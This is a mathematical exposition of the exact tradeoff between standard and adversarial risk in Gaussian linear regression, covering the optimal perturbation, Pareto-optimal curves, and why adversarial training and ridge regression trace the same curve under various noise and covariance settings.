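# The exact tradeoff between standard and adversarial risk in Gaussian linear regression

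## The regression model, the two risks and the adversary's best move

Adversarial training fits a predictive model to withstand small, deliberate changes to its inputs. For each training example, an adversary looks for the change, within a fixed size limit, that makes the model's error as large as possible, and the fitting procedure then minimises the error on the altered examples. The method developed mainly around image classifiers, whose answers can flip when someone makes a change to a picture that is too faint for a person to notice. Linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of input features, is simple enough that one can calculate exactly how adversarial training affects a model's ordinary error and its error under attack.

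### Why a solvable model was wanted

Interest in this calculation came from experiments in which adversarial training reduced accuracy on unaltered data. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) formulated adversarial training as choosing the model's weights to minimise the maximum loss over perturbations. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, their network classified 95.2% of unaltered test images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. But the adversarially trained network still classified 45.8% correctly under the strongest attack they ran against it.

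A year later Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, measured how accuracy on unaltered images falls as the attack used in training gets stronger. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network scored 92.20%. Adversarial training lowered this to 89.64% when the adversary could change each pixel by up to 2/255 of its range, 86.54% at 4/255 and 79.57% at 8/255. Under attack at 8/255, the ordinary network classified no images correctly, while the adversarially trained one classified 41.93% correctly. With few training examples, adversarial training instead raised accuracy on unaltered images, most clearly on the MNIST handwritten digits, but this benefit shrank and then reversed as the training set grew.

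Better methods have not removed the loss. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust image classifiers with ordinary networks of the same or a related architecture and found mean losses of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the kind of attack. About half of the comparisons used a related architecture, and without them the range is 4.0 to 14.0 points. Only two robust models beat their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points.

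Tsipras and colleagues showed that the loss can come from the task itself rather than from a defect in the training method. They constructed a two-class problem in which one feature agrees with the label 95% of the time and many other features each correlate with it only weakly. The average of the weak features predicts the label almost perfectly, but an adversary who can shift every feature by a small amount can make them all correlate with the wrong label. In this problem, a classifier that is right on 99% of ordinary inputs is right on at most 19% of attacked ones, no matter how much data it is trained on.

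Their theorem gives a bound for a distribution chosen to bring out the conflict. It does not give the best achievable accuracy under attack for every level of ordinary accuracy in a more generic problem. It also does not apply to the reversal with few examples, because it assumes full knowledge of the distribution. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020) studied both problems in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, using a model whose errors have closed forms. Because a regression model predicts a number, they measure it by its risk, the expected squared error, where lower is better.

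### The model and its scaling

An input x consists of p features, which are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. A vector θ0 of true weights, which the learner does not know, determines the label y up to noise:

y = x·θ0 + w

Here x·θ0 is the sum of each feature times its weight, and w is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance pσ², so the noise level σ is the standard deviation of the noise divided by √p. The signal size V is ‖θ0‖/√p, where ‖·‖ is Euclidean length. The learner uses n examples to choose a weight vector θ, then predicts x·θ for a new input. The weight norm N is ‖θ‖/√p.

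These divisions by p come from the size of the attack. The squared length of x is a sum of p terms with mean 1, so an input has length close to √p. The adversary may add any vector Δ of length at most ε, and this budget stays of order one as p grows. The perturbation therefore becomes negligible relative to a typical input. Dohmatob and Scetbon (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, call such an attack "genuinely small".

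A perturbation Δ changes the prediction by Δ·θ, which can be as large as ε‖θ‖ = εN√p. The noise has standard deviation σ√p. Both grow as √p, so the damage stays comparable to the error the model makes without an adversary, and squared errors divided by p converge to finite limits.

Suppose that p = 1000, σ = V = 1 and ε = 0.5, and that the learner has found the true weights. An input has length about 31.6, so the perturbation is 1.6% as long. The noise has standard deviation 31.6, and the adversary can add 15.8 to the error. A perturbation of the same length in a random direction would typically move the prediction by only about 0.5. The adversary's perturbation has about thirty times the effect because it shifts each feature to push the prediction the same way, so a thousand small effects add up instead of cancelling.

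Javanmard and colleagues point out that classification behaves worse in this respect. For Gaussian inputs, every classifier's error under adversarial Euclidean perturbations approaches 100% as the dimension grows. Regression avoids this because squared error varies smoothly with the prediction, which leaves a meaningful tradeoff to compute.

The adversary's budget during training, ε, can differ from its budget at test time, ε_test. Adversarial training produces a range of models as ε varies with ε_test fixed.

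### The worst perturbation

The adversary moves second, so it knows the weights θ as well as the example, including the label y. It may change x but not y. The residual r = y − x·θ is the prediction error, and replacing x with x + Δ changes it to r − Δ·θ.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Δ·θ lies between −ε‖θ‖ and ε‖θ‖ for every Δ of length at most ε. It reaches the two ends only when Δ has full length ε and points exactly along θ or exactly against it. To make r − Δ·θ as large as possible in absolute value, the adversary picks the end whose sign is opposite to that of r:

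Δ = −ε · sign(r) · θ/‖θ‖

The size of the error then becomes

|y − x·θ| + ε‖θ‖

In an example with two features, let θ = (3, 4), which has length 5, and let x = (1, 1) and y = 6. The model predicts 7, which is 1 too high. With ε = 0.5, the adversary adds (0.3, 0.4) to x, which raises the prediction to 3 × 1.3 + 4 × 1.4 = 9.5. The error grows from 1 to 3.5, an increase of 0.5 × 5 = 2.5.

The worst perturbation is the same vector for every input x, except that its sign depends on the sign of the residual. The harm it does depends on the weights only through their length. Javanmard and colleagues derive this result from the trust-region subproblem, a known optimisation problem, but the inequality above is enough to prove it. Neural networks have no such formula, so Madry and colleagues had to search for a bad perturbation of each CIFAR-10 training image with seven steps of gradient ascent.

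Because the inner maximisation has a closed form, adversarial training for linear regression is an ordinary minimisation. The learner chooses θ to minimise the average over the training examples of (|y − x·θ| + ε‖θ‖)². Multiplying out the square splits this average into

- the average squared error,
- ε²‖θ‖²,
- 2ε‖θ‖ times the average absolute error.

Adversarial training with ε = 0 is least squares, which minimises only the average squared error. Ridge regression adds a penalty λ‖θ‖², where the learner chooses λ. The penalty favours shorter weight vectors, even if they fit somewhat worse. For example, with unlimited data from this model, least squares recovers the true weights θ0, while ridge regression shrinks them to θ0/(1 + λ). Adversarial training minimises the ridge objective with λ = ε² plus the last term in the list, which also penalises length and does so more heavily when the model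 fits badly.

### Standard risk and adversarial risk

Standard risk, SR, is the expected squared error on a fresh, unperturbed example, divided by p. Adversarial risk, AR, is the same quantity when the adversary applies the worst perturbation of size at most ε_test to that example. Both are averages over the new example only, with the weights held fixed.

Substituting the formula for y into the residual gives r = w − x·(θ − θ0). This is a sum of independent Gaussian variables, so r is itself Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance pσ² + ‖θ − θ0‖². Dividing the variance by p gives the first risk:

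SR = σ² + ‖θ − θ0‖²/p

No model can get below σ², the part due to noise, and the rest is the squared distance from the true weights.

For the second risk one averages (|r| + ε_test‖θ‖)². The square again has three parts: the average of r², which is p·SR; the constant ε_test²‖θ‖²; and the cross term 2ε_test‖θ‖ times the average of |r|. Only the last needs any work. A standard Gaussian variable Z has density e^(−z²/2)/√(2π), so by symmetry the mean of |Z| is 2/√(2π) times the integral of z·e^(−z²/2) from zero to infinity. That integral equals 1, and 2/√(2π) = √(2/π), about 0.798. Since r is a Gaussian variable with standard deviation √(p·SR), the average of |r| is √(2/π)·√(p·SR). Writing ‖θ‖ as N√p and dividing everything by p gives

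AR = SR + ε_test²N² + 2√(2/π) · ε_test · N · √SR

If every residual had the same absolute value, the constant √(2/π) would be 1 and AR would equal (√SR + ε_test N)². The residuals actually vary in size, so their average absolute value is smaller than their root mean square, which makes the cross term smaller.

The formula extends to Gaussian features with any covariance and to attacks bounded in any norm. In this general version, the dual norm of the weight vector replaces its Euclidean length. If the adversary may change each feature by up to a fixed amount, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Dohmatob and Scetbon, who give this version, find it hard to analyse and settle for results that are correct up to constant factors. The exact results depend on independent features and Euclidean attacks.

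### Pareto-optimal pairs

AR depends on the weights only through SR and N, so a model's distance from θ0 and its norm determine both of its risks, however it was produced. When ε_test is above zero, AR increases in each of these two quantities with the other held fixed. Dohmatob and Scetbon attribute the conflict to the fact that SR is smallest at the true weights while the norm is smallest at zero, so no single model minimises both.

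Pareto optimality is the usual notion of a best compromise between conflicting objectives. A pair (SR, AR) is Pareto-optimal when no other achievable pair is at least as low on both risks and lower on one. If one model achieves (1, 2) and another (3, 4), the first has lower risk on both, so the second is not Pareto-optimal. If the second achieved (3, 1) instead, neither would rule out the other, and the choice between them would depend on how much one cares about attacks.

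If two models have the same weight norm, the one with the lower SR also has the lower AR, because AR increases with SR when the norm is fixed. Every Pareto-optimal model must therefore have the smallest SR possible at its weight norm, so the search for good compromises reduces to finding the weights that minimize SR at each norm.

Three models illustrate the formulas, with σ = V = 1 and ε_test = 0.5. The first uses the true weights θ0. The second uses weights of the same length at right angles to θ0, so ‖θ − θ0‖²/p = 2 by Pythagoras. The third is the zero predictor, which always outputs 0.

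| Weights | N | SR | AR |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights θ0 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 0.25 + 0.798 = 2.048 |
| Same length, at right angles to θ0 | 1 | 3 | 3 + 0.25 + 1.382 = 4.632 |
| Zero | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The second model has the same norm as the true weights and three times their SR, so both its risks are higher than theirs. On unperturbed inputs, the true weights have half the risk of the zero predictor, 1 against 2. Under attack they do slightly worse, 2.048 against 2, even though they are the weights that generate the labels. The zero predictor ignores its input, so the adversary can't change its prediction. The adversarial risk of the true weights, 1 + ε_test² + 2√(2/π)·ε_test, reaches 2 at a test budget of about 0.48. Below that budget the true weights do better under attack, and above it the zero predictor does.

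The true weights are Pareto-optimal because every other model has a higher SR. Their pair (1, 2.048) is one end of the optimal curve, the set of all Pareto-optimal pairs. The zero predictor is not on that curve, because a model that halves every true weight has a lower SR and a lower AR. That model has N = 0.5, SR = 1.25 and AR = 1.25 + 0.0625 + 0.446 ≈ 1.759.

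## Unlimited data: the optimal curve and why adversarial training traces it

Like the zero predictor, the halved model is not on the optimal curve, but it is very close. The calculation of the curve assumes that the learner knows the true weights θ0, as it would with unlimited data, so it does not depend on training set size.

### Only scaled-down true weights can be optimal

A Pareto-optimal model has the smallest SR possible at its weight norm, so its weights are the vector of that length nearest to θ0. That vector points in the same direction as θ0, so every Pareto-optimal model has weights cθ0 for some number c. The shrinkage factor c lies between 0 and 1, because any c above 1 gives both a larger norm and a higher SR than c = 1.

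Write k for the constant √(2/π) ≈ 0.798. The weights cθ0 have norm cV and lie at distance (1 − c)V√p from θ0, so their risks are

SR = σ² + (1 − c)²V²

AR = SR + ε_test²c²V² + 2k · ε_test · cV · √SR

The search over p weights is now a search over one number, c. The remaining step is to find which values of c give points on the curve.

### Minimising a weighted sum of the two risks

Javanmard and colleagues find the curve by a standard method for problems with two objectives. They choose a weight λ ≥ 0, minimise λ·SR + AR over all weight vectors θ, and repeat this for every λ. With λ = 0 only the risk under attack counts, and as λ grows the solution moves towards the lowest SR. (This λ is unrelated to the penalty in ridge regression, which has the symbol μ below.)

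In a plot with SR on the horizontal axis and AR on the vertical axis, the pairs with the same value of λ·SR + AR lie on a line of slope −λ. Minimising the sum moves this line down and to the left until it just touches the set of achievable pairs. If λ > 0, any pair where it touches is Pareto-optimal, because a better pair would lie on a lower line.

The method doesn't skip any optimal pairs, because SR and AR are both convex in the weights. SR is a squared distance plus a constant. AR is an average, over examples, of the largest squared error that a perturbation can cause, and both taking a maximum and averaging preserve convexity. The midpoint of two weight vectors therefore has an SR and an AR no higher than the averages of theirs, so the boundary of the achievable region cannot curve inward. If it did, the line would jump across the inward curve and miss the optimal pairs there.

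To minimise the sum, set its gradient with respect to θ to zero. SR has a gradient proportional to θ − θ0, the squared norm has a gradient proportional to θ, and the cross term N√SR contributes some of each. After division by common factors, the condition is

(1 + λ + kε_test/A)(θ − θ0) + (ε_test² + kε_test A)θ = 0

where A = √SR/N is the ratio of the model's root mean squared error to its weight norm, both scaled by √p. The brackets are plain numbers, so θ must be a multiple of θ0, as the geometric argument requires. Solving for θ gives Proposition 3.2 of Javanmard and colleagues:

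θ = θ0/(1 + γ), with γ = (ε_test² + kε_test A)/(1 + λ + kε_test/A)

The shrinkage factor is thus c = 1/(1 + γ). This is not yet an explicit solution, because A depends on γ. Substituting N = V/(1 + γ) and SR = σ² + γ²V²/(1 + γ)² into the definition of A gives

A = √((1 + γ)²σ² + γ²V²)/V

One value of γ satisfies both equations, and alternating between them finds it. With σ = V = 1, ε_test = 0.5 and λ = 0, starting from γ = 0 gives A = 1, and the equation for γ then gives 0.464. Further rounds give 0.685, 0.800 and 0.861, and the sequence converges to 0.933, which corresponds to a shrinkage factor of 0.517.

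The numerator of γ contains the two terms that push the weights towards zero, the squared-attack term and the cross term. The denominator contains the terms that pull them towards θ0. Raising λ strengthens only the pull towards θ0, so γ falls and the weights shrink less.

### The curve for σ = V = 1 and a test budget of 0.5

Javanmard and colleagues plot the optimal curve for these values. The table lists models for c from 1 down to 0, each with the weight λ for which it minimises the sum.

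| c | SR | AR | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 2.048 | limit as λ → ∞ |
| 0.9 | 1.010 | 1.934 | 4.90 |
| 0.8 | 1.040 | 1.851 | 1.72 |
| 0.7 | 1.090 | 1.796 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 1.160 | 1.766 | 0.23 |
| 0.517 | 1.233 | 1.758 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.250 | 1.759 | none |
| 0.4 | 1.360 | 1.772 | none |
| 0.3 | 1.490 | 1.805 | none |
| 0.2 | 1.640 | 1.854 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.810 | 1.920 | none |
| 0 | 2.000 | 2.000 | none |

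The optimal curve starts at the true weights, where SR is 1 and AR is 2.048, and ends at c ≈ 0.517, where SR is about 1.23 and AR is about 1.758. Along the curve, SR rises while AR falls. Reducing c further raises both risks, so models with smaller c are worse on both than the model at the end of the curve. The halved model is one of these, with an AR 0.0003 higher and an SR 0.017 higher.

The amount AR falls for a given rise in SR varies greatly along the curve. Shrinking the true weights θ0 by 1% raises SR by 0.0001 and lowers AR by about 0.013. SR is at its minimum at θ0, so a small move away from θ0 barely changes it, while AR starts to fall at once. This is also why no finite λ gives exactly c = 1. Near the other end of the curve, going from c = 0.6 to c = 0.517 raises SR by 0.073 and lowers AR by only 0.007. The slope of the curve at each point is −λ, so λ is the rate at which AR falls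 as SR rises. At c = 0.8, raising SR by 0.01 lowers AR by about 0.017.

### What adversarial training converges to

With unlimited data, the average that adversarial training minimises becomes an expected value, which is p times the adversarial risk at budget ε. So the trained model is the one that minimises AR for an adversary whose test budget is ε. The calculation for this model is Proposition 3.2 again, with λ = 0 and ε in place of ε_test:

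θ = θ0/(1 + γ), with γ = (ε² + kεA)/(1 + kε/A)

The trained model is a scaled-down θ0, like the optimal ones. This formula does not depend on the test budget, which affects only the scores of the trained models and therefore which of them lie on the optimal curve.

For the trained model to coincide with the optimal model for weight λ, the two expressions for γ must agree. The two models then have the same A, and the condition is

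(ε² + kεA)/(1 + kε/A) = (ε_test² + kε_test A)/(1 + λ + kε_test/A)

where A belongs to the optimal model. The left side increases steadily from 0 without limit as ε grows, so each λ ≥ 0 has exactly one matching training budget. Solving for λ shows where it lies:

λ = (ε_test − ε)(ε_test + ε + kA + kε·ε_test/A) / (ε(ε + kA))

Every factor in λ except ε_test − ε is positive, so λ is positive when the training budget ε is smaller than the test budget, zero when they are equal, and negative when ε is larger. As ε goes to 0, λ grows without limit. Training budgets from 0 to ε_test therefore trace the whole optimal curve, from the true weights to the model with the lowest AR. Larger budgets produce models off the curve.

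These are the trained models for the same example:

| Training budget ε | λ | c | SR | AR at ε_test = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | limit as λ → ∞ | 1 | 1.000 | 2.048 |
| 0.1 | 6.2 | 0.917 | 1.007 | 1.951 |
| 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.827 | 1.030 | 1.871 |
| 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.732 | 1.072 | 1.810 |
| 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.629 | 1.138 | 1.772 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.517 | 1.233 | 1.758 |
| 0.6 | none | 0.396 | 1.365 | 1.773 |

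In this example, underestimating the test budget is better than overestimating it. Training at 0.4 or 0.6 gives nearly the same AR, but SR is 1.138 for the model trained at 0.4 and 1.365 for the one trained at 0.6. At training budgets of √π/2 ≈ 0.886 and above, the trained model is the zero predictor.

### Theorem 3.5 and the order of limits

Theorem 3.5 of Javanmard and colleagues is the formal version of the sweep. For every λ ≥ 0 there is a training budget ε, depending on σ, V, ε_test and λ, at which both risks of the trained model converge to those of the optimal model. In the theorem, n and p first grow together with n/p held at δ, and only then does δ go to infinity. A direct proof has to take the limits in that order. With p fixed, an average over more and more examples approaches its expected value, but here the number of weights grows too, and the training average might still be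 far from it for some weight vectors.

With high probability, the training objective is within a fraction η of p times the adversarial risk at budget ε for all weight vectors at once, where η is of order 1/√δ. Each residual is a combination of p + 1 independent Gaussian variables (the features and the noise), so the n residuals together equal an n × (p + 1) Gaussian matrix times a vector of squared length p·SR. Standard bounds on such matrices hold for every choice of that vector at once, and they keep both the average squared residual and the average absolute residual within a fraction η of their expected values. The trained model's adversarial risk at budget ε is therefore at most (1 + η)/(1 − η) times the smallest possible.

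Being close in risk also means being close in weights. One can rewrite the adversarial risk at budget ε as

(1 − k)(SR + ε²N²) + k(√SR + εN)²

Both parts are convex, and the first contains the squared distance from θ0, so moving a distance d from the minimiser raises the risk by at least (1 − k)d²/p, or about 0.2d²/p. As δ grows, η goes to 0, so d²/p does too. The trained model's SR and norm then approach those of the minimiser, and so does its AR at any test budget. Finding how far the trained model is from the curve at a given δ takes a finer calculation than this bound.

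The proof that Javanmard and colleagues posted in February 2020 is longer and uses the large-δ limit of their formulas for finite δ. It ends with a different equation for γ, whose denominator is 1 − (ε/A)² instead of 1 + kε/A. Under that equation, λ = 0 does not correspond to ε = ε_test. In the example, λ = 0 would correspond to a training budget of about 0.42, but the model trained at 0.42 has an AR of 1.767 at test budget 0.5, above the minimum of 1.758. The equation is therefore wrong, but the direct argument still proves the theorem.

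### Ridge regression traces the same curve

With unlimited data, ridge regression traces the same curve as adversarial training. A ridge penalty μ shrinks the true weights to θ0/(1 + μ), so varying μ produces the same models. For the lowest risk under attack, adversarial training requires setting the training budget equal to the test budget, while ridge regression requires finding μ = γ, which is 0.933 in the example and depends on σ and V as well as on the test budget.

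Ridge regression with μ = ε_test² has an AR at most 1.8 times the smallest possible, and choosing this μ requires only the test budget. Since 2ab ≤ a² + b², the cross term in AR is at most k(SR + ε_test²N²), so AR lies between SR + ε_test²N² and 1.8 times that sum. Ridge regression with this μ minimises the sum exactly, which gives the bound. In the example, μ = 0.25 gives c = 0.8 and an AR of 1.851, which is 5% above the minimum.

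Dohmatob and Scetbon (2024), in *Precise Accuracy / Robustness Tradeoffs in Regression*, prove a version of this for correlated features and for attacks measured in any norm, with the dual norm of the weights in the penalty. They also show that penalties between 0 and ε_test² are enough to get within a constant factor of the best AR at every allowed level of SR. They describe robustness as a "free lunch" once the allowed excess SR reaches that of the model with penalty ε_test², but this is true only up to the constant factor. In the example, that point is c = 0.8, and beyond it AR on the exact curve still falls from 1.851 to 1.758 as SR rises from 1.04 to 1.23.

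### Correlated features and unequal variances

Real features rarely have equal variances and no correlation. Let Σ be the matrix of their covariances, which is the identity matrix in the model so far. Xing, Zhang and Cheng (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression*, proved that the weights with the lowest adversarial risk are then

θ = (Σ + μI)⁻¹Σθ0

where I is the identity matrix. This is the ridge solution with unlimited data, and the penalty μ depends on the attack. Their equation for μ, rearranged, is μ = (ε² + kεA)/(1 + kε/A), the same as the formula for γ above. They work with labels that contain no noise, so the error inside A is only the part due to wrong weights, and they remark that Gaussian noise leaves the properties similar.

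When the features have unequal variances, the solution no longer points along θ0. If the features are independent, the ridge solution multiplies the weight of a feature with variance s by s/(s + μ). With μ = 1, a feature of variance 4 keeps 80% of its weight and a feature of variance 0.25 keeps 20%. The adversary can exploit a weight equally well on any feature, but a weight on a low-variance feature contributes less to the predictions, so the solution shrinks it more.

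The sweep works for any Σ, because every step that matters uses only SR and the weight norm. With covariance Σ, the gradient of SR is proportional to Σ(θ − θ0) instead of θ − θ0, and nothing else in the derivation changes. Setting the gradient of λ·SR + AR to zero gives

(1 + λ + kε_test/A)Σ(θ − θ0) + (ε_test² + kε_test A)θ = 0

The solution is a ridge estimator with μ = (ε_test² + kε_test A)/(1 + λ + kε_test/A), and adversarial training at budget ε gives a ridge estimator with μ = (ε² + kεA)/(1 + kε/A). The optimal and trained models again belong to the same one-parameter family, and the equation linking ε to λ is unchanged, with λ = 0 at ε = ε_test. Label noise enters through A, so the argument also covers noisy labels. If the test budget is so large that the zero predictor is the best model under attack, the curve ends at that predictor, which adversarial training produces for every budget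 above a threshold.

Without noise, Xing and colleagues find two thresholds for ε. The true weights have the lowest adversarial risk up to the lower threshold, and the zero predictor does from the upper one on. For independent features of equal variance 1, the thresholds are k ≈ 0.798 and 1/k ≈ 1.253. The lower threshold exists because the true weights make no error when there is no noise. Shrinking them by a small fraction h lowers the squared attack term by 2hε²V², but it also creates an error that adds 2hkεV² through the cross term, so shrinking lowers the adversarial risk only if ε is above k. With noise, the true weights already have a nonzero error, which a small shrinkage barely changes, so some shrinkage lowers the adversarial risk for any positive ε.

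The gain from the right penalty can be large when the features are correlated. In one simulated problem with 300 correlated features, ten of which have non-zero weights, the true weights have adversarial risks of 1, 4 and 9 at budgets of 1, 2 and 3. The zero predictor has a risk of 1.89 at every budget, while the ridge solution has risks of 0.78, 1.31 and 1.61 at those budgets. If the features were independent with equal variance, the ridge solution would already be zero at a budget of 2.

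The best weights under attack depend on θ0, Σ and the budget, so a learner can also estimate them without adversarial training. Xing and colleagues propose estimating θ0 and Σ by ordinary methods and substituting the estimates into the ridge formula. When they use least squares for θ0 and p log n is small compared with n, the expected squared distance from the best weights is of order p/n, or 1/δ, times the variance of the labels. They also prove that no method can improve on this order on every such problem. Some error remains even with noiseless labels, because the learner still has to estimate Σ. Estimating Σ requires only inputs, so extra unlabelled examples reduce that part of the error.

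## How the optimal curve moves with noise and perturbation budget

The curve for σ = V = 1 and a test budget of 0.5 is one member of a family. With unlimited data, the noise level, the signal size and the test budget determine the curve, and dividing both risks by V² leaves only two quantities. For the weights cθ0, with s = σ/V,

SR/V² = s² + (1 − c)²

AR/V² = s² + (1 − c)² + ε_test²c² + 2k · ε_test · c · √(s² + (1 − c)²)

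V now appears only inside s. Multiplying every label by ten multiplies σ and V by ten and both risks by 100, but leaves the optimal values of c unchanged. The test budget also stays the same, because it is a distance between inputs, which have not changed. The curve therefore depends only on σ/V and ε_test.

### Labels without noise

When σ = 0, the model cθ0 makes an error only because it shrinks the weights, so √SR = (1 − c)V. The square root in the cross term disappears, and AR is a quadratic in c:

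AR/V² = 1 − 2(1 − kε_test)c + (1 + ε_test² − 2kε_test)c²

It is smallest at

c = (1 − kε_test)/(1 + ε_test² − 2kε_test)

This value is above 1 when the budget is below k ≈ 0.798. AR then falls as c rises from 0 to 1, so the true weights have both the lowest AR and the lowest SR. The optimal curve is a single point, with an SR of 0 and an AR of ε_test²V², and there is no tradeoff. When the budget is above 1/k = √(π/2) ≈ 1.253, the numerator is negative and AR is lowest at c = 0, the zero predictor. Xing and colleagues found these two thresholds.

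Between the thresholds the best model under attack is a partly shrunken one. It keeps 75% of each weight at a budget of 0.9, 50% at 1, 27% at 1.1 and 8% at 1.2. Substituting c into the quadratic gives the lowest adversarial risk, in agreement with the closed form in Xing and colleagues:

AR/V² = (1 − k²)ε_test²/(1 + ε_test² − 2kε_test)

At a budget of 1, the true weights and the zero predictor both have an AR of V², while halving the true weights gives an AR of 0.899V². The squared error and the squared attack term contribute 0.25V² each, and the cross term contributes 0.399V². The reduction comes entirely from variation in the size of the residuals. If they all had the same absolute value, k would be 1, the cross term would be 0.5V², and the halved model's AR would also be V².

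Halving the weights at a budget of 1 raises SR from 0 to 0.25V² and lowers AR by only 0.101V². The tradeoff is much better at the start of the curve, where shrinking the weights by 10% raises SR by 0.01V² and lowers AR by 0.036V².

Adversarial training with unlimited data still traces the whole curve. If ε_test is above 0.798, every training budget from 0 to 0.798 returns the true weights, and budgets from 0.798 to ε_test give the rest of the curve. If ε_test is below 0.798, every training budget up to ε_test returns the true weights, which minimize both risks.

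### Noisy labels

With noisy labels, there is a tradeoff at every positive budget. Shrinking the true weights slightly barely raises standard risk but lowers the cross term of AR, which equals 2kε_test · σV at the true weights.

The effect of noise on the curve depends on measuring error against the noisy label. Xing and colleagues measure it against the noise-free value x·θ0. Under their definition, the true weights have zero standard risk however noisy the training labels are, and they minimize both risks for budgets up to 0.798.

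For small budgets one can calculate the size of the tradeoff. With c = 1 − h, the largest terms in the change in AR relative to the true weights are

h²V² − 2kε_test · σV · h

This is lowest at h = kε_test·σ/V, where AR has fallen by k²ε_test²σ² = (2/π)ε_test²σ². The full move along the curve raises SR by h²V², which is the same amount and is independent of V once h is substituted. Half the shrinkage gives a better tradeoff, with three quarters of the fall in AR for a quarter of the rise in SR.

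With σ = V = 1 and a budget of 0.1, the formula gives 0.0064 for both the rise in SR and the fall in AR. The exact values are 0.0069 and 0.0074. Both are small next to the effect of the attack, which raises the AR of the true weights from 1 to 1.170. The model with the lowest AR removes about 4% of that increase at this budget and 28% at a budget of 0.5.

The formula requires a budget that is small compared with σ/V, not just compared with 1. When the noise is very low and the budget is between σ/V and 0.798, the best shrinkage is roughly

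h = ε_test · (σ/V)/√(k² − ε_test²)

As σ goes to 0, the shrinkage that minimizes adversarial risk falls in proportion to σ, so the curve contracts smoothly to a point. With σ = 0.01V and a budget of 0.5, the best model under attack shrinks the true weights by 0.8%, which lowers adversarial risk by only 0.7%. A tradeoff this small would hardly matter in practice.

At the other extreme, the zero predictor becomes the best model under attack. Raising c slightly from 0 changes AR by

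−2cV² + 2kε_test · cV · √(V² + σ²)

The first term is the gain from predicting a little of the signal, and the second is the new opening for the adversary. The second is at least as large when

ε_test ≥ √(π/2) · V/√(V² + σ²)

Because AR is convex in the weights, a larger c cannot help if a small one does not. The threshold is 1.253 times V/√(V² + σ²), which is the correlation between the label and its best possible prediction, x·θ0. The threshold is 1.253 without noise, 1.121 when σ = V/2, 0.886 when σ = V and 0.560 when σ = 2V. Noise lowers the threshold because the harm an attack does through the cross term grows with the model's existing error.

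The table shows the model with the lowest AR for several noise levels and budgets. The last two columns compare it with the true weights, in units of V².

| σ/V | ε_test | c | Rise in SR | Fall in AR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.101 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.883 | 0.014 | 0.019 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.729 | 0.073 | 0.112 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.175 | 0.681 | 0.817 |
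| 1 | 0.25 | 0.780 | 0.048 | 0.056 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.517 | 0.233 | 0.290 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.596 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.580 | 0.176 | 0.190 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.117 | 0.779 | 0.859 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3.192 |

More noise and a larger budget both lengthen the curve. At the zero-predictor threshold it reaches its full range, from the true weights (c = 1) to the zero predictor (c = 0). As the budget grows past the threshold, the end point stays at SR = AR = σ² + V², while the AR of the true weights keeps rising.

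### Tradeoffs up to a constant factor

Dohmatob and Scetbon also divide regression problems into those with a tradeoff and those without one, but their boundary is different because they count two adversarial risks as equal when their ratio stays below a fixed constant. Like the calculations above, theirs assume Gaussian features and noise and consider all possible weight vectors rather than weights fitted to a finite sample.

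For independent features of variance 1 and Euclidean attacks, Dohmatob and Scetbon find that the true weights are optimal up to a constant factor for budgets up to 1, and the zero predictor is optimal in the same sense above that, whatever the noise. Without noise, the better of the two models has an AR at most 11% above the lowest possible, and the gap is largest at a budget of exactly 1. The gap can be larger with noise. When σ = V and the budget is 1, the true weights have an AR of 3.596V² and the zero predictor has 2V². The true weights still count as optimal under this result, although their AR is 1.8 times the lowest possible.

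Constant factors matter less when features have very unequal variances, because the gap between the true weights and the best model can then grow without limit. In the main example of Dohmatob and Scetbon, the j-th feature has a variance of about j^(−b), with b above 1, and its squared true weight is about j^(−a). The number of features goes to infinity, and the risks are not divided by p. Since b is above 1, inputs have bounded length, so an attack is small only if its budget is small compared with 1.

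The critical value is a = 1. The signal has finite variance for every a ≥ 0, but the squared length of the true weights, the sum of j^(−a), stays bounded as p grows only when a > 1. For a ≤ 1, the true weights get longer as p grows, so an adversary with a fixed budget can do more harm. Most of the extra length comes from the weights on features with tiny variances, which contribute little to the prediction. Ridge regression shrinks those weights, which removes most of the length and raises SR only slightly.

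For a below 1 they also give the lowest AR among models whose SR exceeds σ² by at most τ² times the signal variance. Up to a constant factor it is

σ² + τ² + ε_test² · τ^(−2q/(1 − q)), with q = (1 − a)/b

Suppose a = 0.5 and b = 2, so that q = 0.25 and the last exponent is −2/3. With a budget of 0.1, a model that may give up only a millionth of the signal variance (τ = 0.001) has an AR of order σ² + 1. Without a limit on SR, the lowest AR is of order σ² + 0.03, and reaching it requires giving up roughly 3% of the signal variance. In this example, a small sacrifice in SR lowers AR by an order of magnitude, which no sacrifice of that size could do in the independent-feature model.

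Dohmatob and Scetbon conclude that accuracy and robustness are aligned when a is above 1. Their simulations with 10,000 features are consistent with this. As least squares gets more data, its adversarial risk approaches that of the true weights, and that risk is near the optimum when a is above 1 and far from it otherwise. However, the exact curve usually still has some tradeoff. With noise, it has one for any covariance and any positive budget, for the same reason as with independent features.

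Even without noise, the exact condition is stricter than a > 1. The lower threshold of Xing and colleagues for a general covariance Σ is

k · ‖θ0‖/√(θ0ᵀΣ⁻¹θ0)

Below this budget, the true weights minimise both risks. Under the power laws, θ0ᵀΣ⁻¹θ0 is the sum of j^(b − a), which is bounded only when a > b + 1. For a between 1 and b + 1, the threshold goes to 0 as p grows, so any fixed budget creates a tradeoff once p is large enough, though this tradeoff changes AR by at most a constant factor.

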